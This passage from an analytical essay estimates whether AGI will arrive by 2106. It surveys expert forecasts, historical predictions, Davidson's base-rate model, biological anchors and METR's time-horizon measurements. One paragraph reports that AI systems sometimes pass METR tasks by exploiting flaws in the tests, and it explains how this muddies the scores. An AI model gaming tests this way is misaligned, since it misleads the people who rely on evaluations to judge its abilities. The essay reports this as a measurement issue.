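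The October forecast puts a 75% probability on the general system arriving by 2036, seventy years before the eighty-year window closes in 2106. In February 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) showed a 1.7% probability for dates after 2199. The community's probability of arrival by 2106 is therefore probably well above 90%.

That figure deserves less weight than LEAP's. People who choose to forecast AGI on a website may be more excited about it than others, and the milestone is easier than LEAP's in most respects. The scoring also gives users little reason to be careful about the far future, since someone who expects AI in 2150 won't live to collect the points.

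### How accurate the forecasts have been

The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier tournament gives the longest record. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part between June and October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer.

Four of these were about AI's test scores or performance in competitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

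| What AI achieved | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

All four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved after 2022, so it is fairer to count the superforecasters' misses as one large error than as four. If the outcomes were unrelated, the superforecasters' answers would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen.

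The same people were too optimistic about green technology. In 2022, the median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity also cost far more than either group expected. So a general habit of doubting new technology doesn't explain their mistake about AI.

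Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The group median was considerably more accurate than the typical individual, but it did not beat the trend method either.

LEAP's panelists have also underestimated the pace of AI progress. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best system to solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader of the article objects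 that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while earlier models had together solved three, with none solving more than one. The improvement was real, but in a set this small, a few problems can change the percentage a lot.

AI nearly reached another forecast, this one from the eighth wave, before the survey had closed. Panelists predicted the length of the longest software task that an AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. On 8 May, METR, the organization that makes the measurement, published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that more than seven months of the year remained.

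Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares a wider set of forecasts with what happened. Todd, a LEAP panel member, found that his own forecasts were also too slow. In 2025, he expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, by the end of 2026, but the score had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while experts did somewhat better.

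Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. Todd also thinks his central estimate of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high, though he says revenue is still within his forecast range. His comparison is informal, and he had already published an argument for early AGI, so he may have favored questions that the cautious forecasters got wrong, but the institute's own results agree with it.

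The heads of AI companies did fairly well in Todd's comparison. He thinks they were a little too optimistic, and that events they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen. In a discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, one contributor argues that outside forecasters deserve more trust because these executives have strong incentives to promise rapid progress. The executives do have those incentives, but the outside forecasters made larger errors over these eighteen months.

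### From benchmark scores to distant dates

Forecasters who underestimate how fast AI improves may also predict AGI too late. Todd attributes part of his error to doubting that the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He often guessed a value halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the new one. A panelist who did the same when forecasting AGI would have chosen too late a date.

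Todd's other explanation, that he had misread how benchmark scores rise, has less bearing on AGI. When a system's ability improves steadily, a rise from 2% to 4% may represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects scores to rise by the same number of percentage points each time will be surprised by the second rise, even if they know how quickly AI is improving.

High scores can also overstate what a system can do. In LEAP's fifth wave, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy, by 2028, while the median expert said 2030. The institute's blog post called the superforecasters the most "bullish" group. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) replies that the post left out their written reservations. Many of the questions are about weather, sport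 and finance, where an AI benefits from easy access to data. The human score comes from a single exercise in 2024, and with enough AI entries, one might beat it by luck. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells human superforecasters' forecasts, but the panelists wrote the reservations themselves.

AI has since done well at forecasting outside that benchmark. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time, and that AIs also took second and fifth place. The superforecasters had good reasons to distrust the benchmark, but their date of 2028 may still be too late.

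The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no relationship between 2022 tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions and their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. This suggests that near-term accuracy is a poor way to choose between long-term forecasts, although the comparison covered risks rather than dates for AGI.

There is also little evidence about how well anyone forecasts over decades. A 2015 study described in the Hindustan Times found that superforecasters could judge events 300 days away as well as ordinary forecasters could judge those 60 days away. That is an impressive advantage, but 2106 is about a hundred times further away than 300 days.

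The recent errors are a good reason to move LEAP's conditional dates of 2039, 2050 and 2065 earlier. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many people shortened their timelines after a new METR report, and argues that they should have done so months before. LEAP's panelists answered in the spring, so their forecasts may already be outdated.

The errors are weaker evidence about the 20% chance that AGI won't arrive before 2100. If a panelist decides that AI will progress twice as fast as she used to believe, she might move her forecast for AGI from 2074 to 2050. Both dates are within eighty years, so her answer to the eighty-year question stays the same. It changes only to the extent that she had expected AGI in the century or so after 2106. If she doubted that AGI would arrive because she thought present methods can't produce it at all, or that governments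 will stop the work, faster progress on benchmarks might not change her answer much. LEAP's published figures don't separate people who expect AGI after 2100 from people who expect it never to come, so they can't show how much of the 20% would remain after correcting for speed.

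## Past predictions and historical base rates

Researchers have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of their dates have passed without it. The failed predictions, which critics often cite as a reason to distrust current forecasts, were nearly all for the next few decades. They are only indirect evidence about an eighty-year forecast, since one made when the field began in 1956 would not come due until 2036.

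### Early forecasts

Muehlhauser (2016), in a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, traced the best-known early predictions to their original sources. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1960 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". He still expected people to keep many jobs, such as those involving face-to-face contact, because machines would have their smallest advantage there. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI in the modern sense.

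Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating AI within a generation. *Life* magazine quoted him in 1970 as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it, and the article contains many errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald Turing". The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any human in 1994, give or take ten years.

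Other computer scientists were more cautious. In a 1972 survey, 67 computer scientists working in or near AI predicted when computers would reach adult human level. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said later than that. The fifty years ended in 2022, so about 59% of respondents were too early. John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI project, told a reporter in 1977 that human-level AI would take "five to 500 years". Forecasts like his are less likely to become famous. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* argues that people who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to put their predictions on record.

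After the early 1970s, few experts published dates. Muehlhauser found only three individual predictions from 1971 to 1992, two of them by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who extrapolated the growth of computing power to the point where a machine would match the human brain. The futurist Ray Kurzweil later made a similar argument from Moore's law, the long exponential improvement in computer chips. He expects a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029 and the Singularity, a period of explosive technological change, to come in 2045.

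These projections depend on the assumption that researchers mainly lack computing power. Davidson (2021) estimates in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* that computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable in about 2000, but human-level AI did not follow. Kurzweil's two dates are still in the future. Muehlhauser (2019) found in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that people often state long-range forecasts too vaguely for anyone to score, which makes it difficult to grade forecasters like Kurzweil on their nearer predictions.

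### The Armstrong and Sotala collection

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which two researchers found by searching the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the year the predictor gave a 50% chance or, if the predictor gave a range, its middle. The predictions varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between them were common.

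Armstrong and Sotala used the collection to test the old joke that human-level AI is always about twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put it 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). They concluded that experts knew no more about the date than anyone else.

That conclusion rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, points out that the data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each predictor arrived at a date. Its "expert authority" label meant roughly that the prediction came from an expert's intuition. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong then sorted the predictions by what each predictor did for a living.

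| Group | Predicted AI 10–25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

General-AI researchers and futurists are much more optimistic than the other groups. The last column is the most relevant to the eighty-year claim. About 77% of the predictions by other AI researchers put human-level AI within 75 years of when they were made, which is similar to the probabilities recent panels give for this century.

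The collection is small and unrepresentative, however. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a version with 65 predictions, excluding duplicates and survey summaries. According to Muehlhauser, about 70% of these come from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, or a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. AI Impacts also compared the public statements with surveys of similar people and found that the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later. A bias of that size would matter much less for a question about 2106 than for a choice between 2040 and 2050.

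Armstrong and Sotala also noticed that the 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the whole collection, and inferred that newer ones probably shared their faults. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, forecasters were evenly split between predicting human-level AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By the end of 2010, all three groups of 10-year predictions have failed, but only two groups of 20-year predictions and one group of 30-year predictions. Short-range predictions are therefore overrepresented among the failures, even though forecasters predicted the same way each time. So if the failed predictions resemble the whole collection, newer forecasters may well be predicting differently from older ones.

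A direct comparison of predictions made before and after 2000 avoids this problem. Both groups put human-level AI about equally far ahead, although the six predictions from before 1980 were all more optimistic than the typical prediction. A reasonable person can keep the same expected wait after a decade without success, so the lack of change doesn't necessarily discredit the predictions. On the simple curve used earlier for the researcher surveys, the chance per year stays the same, so someone with a median wait of 30 years in 1990 would still have one of 30 years in 2000.

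### Do people predict AI within their own lifetime?

Some critics suspect that forecasters hope AI will save them from dying. The journalist Kevin Kelly named this idea the Maes-Garreau law in 2007. In its strict form, the law holds that people predict AI will arrive at about the end of their own lives, just in time to save them.

Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of them (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. AI Impacts tested the law by comparing age with the predicted wait. If the law held, older people would predict much shorter waits. For example, a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old who both expect to live to 80 would predict waits of 50 and 20 years. The correlation was −0.017, practically zero.

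These results count against the strict form, but they don't rule out a looser version in which people prefer dates they might live to see. Most adults can expect to live another twenty years, so the many predictions of AI in about twenty years would fit that version whatever the predictor's age. Neither test measured how much a predictor wanted to be saved. A person who has arranged to be preserved also has less need for AI to arrive early.

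### Shulman and Yudkowsky in 2013

*Kim Suozzi’s Cold and Lonely Journey To Outrun Brain Cancer*, an article posted on LessWrong, describes a 23-year-old with brain cancer who sought donations to pay for her cryonic preservation. The cryonics organization Alcor agreed to fund her soon after the interview. The article argues that if Kurzweil is right about 2045, a preserved person won't have to wait very long. Suozzi said she was interested in cryonics largely because his analysis seemed plausible.

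Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term effects of AI, replied in the comments that Kurzweil was too optimistic. He noted that several of Moravec's hardware-based predictions had already failed and that AI had progressed less than Kurzweil expected. Shulman's median date for AI able to do almost anything a human can, assuming no catastrophe, was near the end of the century. When a colleague later asked for an exact year, he averaged his last several predictions and got 2083.

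Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and the founder of LessWrong, was astonished. He wrote that if he believed in such a late date, he would be relieved and upgrade his cryonics coverage. He then listed what he would conclude about the world if AI arrived as late as 2120 without a great catastrophe. If those conclusions proved false, that would be evidence against a late date. More than a decade later, some of both men's arguments can be checked.

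Shulman expected hardware progress to slow dramatically this century because the parts of a chip would soon be the size of atoms. Yudkowsky thought AI would take until 2120 only if Moore's law almost completely halted by 2033 at the latest. Shulman seems to have been right that progress would slow. In figures that Davidson used, the price of computation fell tenfold about every six years between 1956 and 2020, and Davidson expected each tenfold fall to take about eight years until 2036. But developers made up for slower hardware progress by spending more. Between 2012 and 2018, spending on the largest training runs rose more than tenfold every two years.

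**Software.** Shulman looked at performance in games, speech, vision and navigation. Large innovations did not seem to be coming faster than before, and the trends suggested that AI would need decades to match people even on many tasks far easier than general intelligence. Yudkowsky thought that if human-level AI did not arrive until 2120, machine learning must have reached a plateau or never become general. Later evidence has weakened Shulman's case most on software. Davidson cites an OpenAI analysis that found better algorithms had cut the computing needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image recognition test, by a factor of 44 in seven years. According to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the speed at which language models improved in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts.

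AI has reached some milestones earlier than forecast and others later. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists forecasts for particular tasks beside the dates when AI achieved them. AI could write simple sorting programs in Python by 2021, five years ahead of the forecast. It was forecast to fold laundry as well as the best humans by mid-2021, but had not done so when the magazine published the list.

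Shulman said that few people in AI expected AGI by mid-century, apart from groups selected for their enthusiasm. Predictions collected since 2000 partly support him, with medians of 2033 for general-AI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. But his premise no longer holds, since the AI Impacts survey had a median date of 2047 for HLMI by 2023. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computing power have also shifted to earlier dates. They caution that all these methods have serious limitations and that forecasters still have no resolved AGI forecasts to check themselves against.

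Yudkowsky thought a late date for human-level AI would also mean that nobody had solved protein folding, that nanotechnology had disappointed its advocates, and that the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg was wrong about uploading (whole brain emulation). DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction of protein structures in 2020. Nobody has built the molecular machinery that nanotechnology's advocates hoped for. Sandberg's simulation of when uploading might arrive gave a wide range of dates centered on about 2075, so it is too early to say whether he was wrong.

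Shulman, the sceptic in this exchange, also asked whether sixty years of research had covered even half the distance to human-level AI. If it had, and progress continued at the same pace, the other half would take until about 2073. That date and his median estimate of 2083 both fall well within the eighty-year window. On the simple curve used above, a median wait of seventy years from 2013 gives about a 60% chance of human-level AI by 2106.

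### A base rate that ignores how AI works

All these forecasts depend on somebody's judgement about AI. A different approach asks only how long researchers have tried without success.

It starts from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace illustrated with the sunrise. If someone knows only that the sun has risen on each of the past N days, the rule puts the chance that it rises tomorrow at (N + 1)/(N + 2). This is the share of successes after adding one imaginary sunrise and one imaginary failure to the real observations.

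For AI, treat each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Begin with one imaginary success and b imaginary failures, then add m years of real failure. The chance of success in the next year is

1/(b + m + 1)

and the chance of another failure is (b + m)/(b + m + 1). Every further failure adds one to the top and bottom of that fraction, so the chance of n failures in a row is

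(b + m)/(b + m + 1) × (b + m + 1)/(b + m + 2) × … × (b + m + n − 1)/(b + m + n)

Each denominator cancels with the numerator after it, which leaves (b + m)/(b + m + n). The chance of at least one success in the next n years is the remainder:

P = n/(b + m + n)

m is 70, the number of years from 1956 to 2026, and n is 80, the length of the forecast window in years. Laplace's rule sets b to 1, which gives a probability of 80/151, or 53%. If b is 299, the probability is 80/449, or 18%.

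The number b represents how hard the problem looked before anyone had tried to solve it. When m is zero, the formula gives a 50% chance of success within b years, so b is the median wait that a forecaster would have chosen in 1956. Setting b to 1 implies a 50% chance that researchers would succeed in their first year and a 91% chance that they would succeed within ten. Davidson rejects Laplace's value of 1 because nobody should have been that confident about such an ambitious project.

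He looks instead at comparable cases, which he calls reference classes. One is ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. Davidson lists 11 such successes, which took a median of 75 years, and adjusts for the failures the list leaves out. Another is famous mathematical conjectures, which mathematicians have settled at a rate of about 1 in 170 per year. He also considers how rarely a technology transforms work and society. Davidson calls all these arguments fairly weak and settles on a first-year chance between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess. The table applies the formula to several of his values.

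| Chance of success in the first year | b | Where the value comes from | Chance by 2106 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | Laplace's rule | 53% |
| 1/50 | 49 | Optimistic reading of ambitious technologies | 40% |
| 1/100 | 99 | Top of Davidson's range | 32% |
| 1/170 | 169 | Mathematical conjectures | 25% |
| 1/300 | 299 | Davidson's best guess | 18% |
| 1/1000 | 999 | Bottom of Davidson's range | 7% |

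The chance of success by 2106 exceeds 50% only if b is below 10. A forecaster who shared the early optimists' hopes and initially gave a 50% chance of success within twenty years would now get only 47%. Seventy years of failure barely lower the more cautious estimates. With b at 299, the chance of success within eighty years would have been 21% at the start, and it is 18% now. The low figure comes almost entirely from the assumption that the problem was hard, so critics who treat the failures since 1956 as strong evidence against AI this century give them too much weight.

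### How far to trust the base rate

With b at 299, the estimate doesn't depend much on the choice of 1956 as the start. If serious attempts began only in 2000, when computers comparable to the brain became affordable, then m is 26 and the estimate rises from 18% to 20%. With b at 1, it would rise from 53% to 75%, which is another reason to avoid Laplace's value. The count could also start in 5000 BC, since people have arguably wanted to automate their work since then, but ancient years should count for much less because technology advanced so slowly. By Davidson's weightings, all the years before 1956 count as between 139 and 220 modern years, which lowers the 18% to between 12% and 14%.

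Calendar years are a more doubtful unit. A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a visual guide to Davidson's report, objects that AI research has no clear "first trial", let alone a sensible probability for it, and calls the method useless. The length of a trial is easy to handle, since b can be set as a median wait of 299 years whether trials last a month or a decade. Davidson also tried models that require researchers to complete several steps in order. The chances in these models were much lower in the early years, but after a few decades they were within a factor of two of those in his simpler model. The commenter is right that somebody has to choose b, and no data can settle that choice.

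Effort has also grown, so a year of AI research now contains far more work than a year in the 1960s. In one version of his estimate, Davidson therefore counts each 1% increase in the total work done so far as a trial. He assumes that a typical research field grows by 4.3% a year, while the number of AI papers had grown by about 11% a year, so a year of AI research counts as about two and a half years in a typical field. This doubles his best guess for the chance of AGI by 2036, from 4% to 8%. When he instead counts increases in the computing power used for the largest AI system, his best guess rises to 15%.

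The same adjustment would raise the 18% probability for 2106 to about 30%, but only if effort kept growing by 11% a year for all eighty years. Effort would then grow more than four thousandfold, which is hardly possible. Growth in effort is therefore a better reason to raise the probability for the next decade or two than for the whole period.

Davidson's final estimate is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. His less and more optimistic assumptions give 5% and 35% for 2100. The estimate combines the different kinds of trial and includes a 10% chance, before allowing for the failures so far, that AGI is impossible. With a first-year chance of 1/100, using half an imaginary success instead of one lowers the probability for 2100 from 33% to 23%.

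All these figures leave out what AI systems can do. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much effort went into AI and that nobody had built AGI, and he asks what that person should believe. He accepts that evidence about how close researchers are to AGI may matter more, and offers his estimate as a starting point to adjust.

LEAP's median expert gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, while Davidson gives it 20%. Moving from 20% to 80% is a large adjustment, which requires evidence that is sixteen times as likely if AGI arrives this century as if it does not. Someone who starts from 35%, the top of Davidson's range, needs evidence that is about seven times as likely.

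## Trends in AI capability and the case for an early date

The case for an early date rests mostly on measurements of what AI systems can do, which Davidson's base rate leaves out. Forecasters who make this case pick a measure that has grown steadily, choose the level that would amount to human-level AI, and calculate when the trend will reach it. The past growth is documented, but the choice of level and the assumption that growth will continue are judgements.

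Extrapolating present trends usually gives a date for human-level AI within ten years. Large measurement errors would typically add a few years, which matters little over eighty. A greater risk to the eighty-year claim is that growth stops, or that AI keeps improving at measurable tasks without becoming able to do the rest of human work.

### Biological anchors

For several years, the best-known forecast of this kind was *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, which Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and when a developer would be able and willing to pay for that computation.

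Nobody knew how much computation was necessary, so Cotra used biology to set a range. A low estimate counts the operations a brain performs while a person learns. If the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second and a person learns for about 10⁹ seconds (32 years), the total is 10²⁴ operations. A very high estimate, about 10⁴¹, counts the operations of all nervous systems in evolutionary history. Cotra gave most weight to estimates between these two, which were for training artificial neural networks that use roughly as much computation as a brain when they run.

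The other half of the model is the largest amount of computation a developer could afford each year. That amount grows as chips get cheaper, companies spend more, and better algorithms achieve the same result with fewer operations. The forecast date is the first year in which a developer could afford the necessary amount.

Suppose that training a human-level AI needs 10³² operations, developers can now afford the equivalent of 10²⁶, and the affordable amount grows tenfold every three years. Developers could then afford the training in 18 years. If it actually needs a thousand times as many operations, they could afford it in 27 years. Even an error that large delays the date by only nine years, provided that growth continues at the same rate.

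In 2022 Cotra moved her median date from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to cause the larger change. Sarma and colleagues report that models based on computing power now give central dates in the 2030s.

Like Moravec's and Kurzweil's projections, the model relies on a count of operations, which is a poor guide to what a system can do. By 2022, developers had trained language models with more than 10²⁴ operations without producing human-level AI. This doesn't refute Cotra's model, because she had given the one-lifetime estimate little weight, but it shows why forecasters, including Cotra, now prefer to measure ability directly.

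### METR's time horizon

The measurement they cite most often comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, where Cotra now works. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI has a 50% chance of completing. LEAP's panelists forecast the stricter 80% version. An AI with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes, so the horizon measures how difficult the work is rather than how long the AI can keep working.

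METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses an expert's estimate. An AI then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to the human time. In simplified form, the curve is

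P(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^k]

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the AI's 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the result is 50%. If k is 1, the AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h, so its 80% horizon is much shorter than its 50% horizon.

A 50% success rate on tasks of a given length is an average across those tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and sometimes succeeded at the rest.

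The table shows METR's estimates for some leading models. The later ones come from a revised set of tasks, so the comparison is approximate.

| Model | METR published its estimate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | about 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

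From the first row to the last, the horizon grew about six and a half times in ten months, doubling every 3.7 months. It grew more slowly over longer periods. Kwa and colleagues found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of faster growth from 2024. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024.

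Other estimates fall between these figures. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo estimates the current doubling time at four months and Eli Lifland at four and a half. Both work at the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, but predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the recent speed to developers rapidly raising the share of computing they use for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from trial, error and reward. Once that share is large, it can't keep rising so quickly.

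Even people who work with these numbers have been too cautious. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that the longest 50% time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's at 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts already looked much too conservative. She also warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally, since its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

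By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. On 20 November it published an update with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially.

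### How many doublings remain

The 80% horizon suits this calculation better than the 50% horizon, because an employer would hardly call a worker who fails half the time a replacement. The figure that METR published in May was about 3.1 hours. Suppose that human-level AI requires an 80% horizon of 2,000 hours, which is about a working year. The number of doublings needed is

log₂(2,000 / 3.1) ≈ 9.3

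At four months per doubling, this takes about 3.1 years, until mid-2029. At seven months, it takes 5.4 years, until late 2031. For this to take more than eighty years, each doubling would have to take about 8.6 years, nearly fifteen times the seven-month average since 2019.

The choice of 2,000 hours has only a modest effect on the date. Raising the horizon to 80,000 hours, roughly a whole career, would require another 5.3 doublings, or three more years at the slower rate. Kokotajlo chose a similar level for a narrower milestone, the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. In April he cut his estimate of the 80% horizon this requires from three years to one.

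A halt in the trend would matter much more. If growth stopped after four further doublings, the 80% horizon would stay at about 50 hours. Limits on computing power or deliberate pauses could stop growth, so anyone using the calculation needs to estimate separately how likely they are.

### Why a long horizon may not mean human-level AI

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that people share METR's chart widely, often to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. METR does not claim this. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. The people it times are new to the task, so a two-hour horizon means work that would take a freelancer or new employee two hours. Someone who already knows the project might finish much faster.

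Time horizons vary widely between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tested areas such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential trends but very different starting levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If a field lags behind software a thousandfold but improves at the same rate, it's about ten doublings behind, or six years at seven months each. That is a short delay for someone in cryonic storage. The delay could be longer in a field where AI did not improve exponentially.

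The measurement is also weakest for the longest tasks. Cotra notes that METR has few of them and often only guesses how long they take people. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputes the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and questions the scale. For an AI, a task that takes a person 30 minutes is hardly more difficult than one that takes 2 minutes. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes growth look too fast in the years when models were crossing that range. It doesn't affect the newest models in the same way, because above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time.

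Cheating adds more uncertainty. An AI sometimes passes a task by exploiting a flaw in the test, and METR's reviewers have to find these attempts and decide how to score them. Suppose an AI makes 30 attempts at the longest tasks and passes 18, but cheats in six of the passes. Its success rate is 60% if the reviewers accept the six, 40% if they count them as failures, and 50% if they leave them out. With so few long tasks, that decision could move the estimated 50% horizon by many hours.

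AI companies have begun to publish results from their daily work, which is much less tidy than METR's tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its AI agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Results varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them.

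In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses such data to estimate 80% horizons on real work of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is already adjusted for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Extrapolations from METR's chart give horizons 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

An AI needs 12.9 doublings to go from 16 minutes to 2,000 hours, which would take 4.3 years at four months per doubling or 7.5 years at seven. Using the real-world figure therefore delays the date by only a year or two. Even if each doubling took 6.2 years, the AI would reach 2,000 hours by 2106.

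This reply assumes that performance on real work also doubles every few months, which Naam disputes. He finds that OpenAI's real 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Four months is a short period, though. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October, so its agents were improving. They may be getting better at long tasks while still failing too many short ones. If high reliability improves most slowly, a chart of 50% horizons will make human-level AI look closer than it is.

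AI's rapid improvement on software tasks that a computer can grade may not be strong enough evidence to justify moving from Davidson's 20% to LEAP's 80%. We would see this improvement if human-level AI were close, but we might also see it if AI became excellent at gradable work and stayed poor at everything else. Developers can train AI automatically on gradable work, whereas choosing a research direction has no quick test of success.

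METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, AI systems designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, AI systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results suggest that progress on checkable tasks has not fully carried over to tasks that need judgement. If later models improve quickly on the same tasks, the case for an early date will be much stronger.

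### AI that speeds up AI research

All the dates so far assume a constant doubling time. Many forecasters expect progress to accelerate, because AI already helps with AI research. Better AI would speed up the research, which would produce still better AI, and the cycle could repeat. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

Whether the loop sustains itself depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose the next step in ability takes 12 months. Each step makes research s times as fast, but the following step needs d times as much work because researchers have used up the easier ideas. The second step then takes 12 × d/s months, the third 12 × (d/s)² months, and so on.

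- If s is 1.5 and d is 1.2, the steps take 12, 9.6 and 7.7 months. They keep getting shorter, and on paper any number of them fits into five years.
- If s is 1.5 and d is 1.8, the steps take 12, 14.4 and 17.3 months. AI helps just as much as before, but progress slows down.

Evidence that AI speeds up research is therefore not enough to show that progress will keep accelerating.

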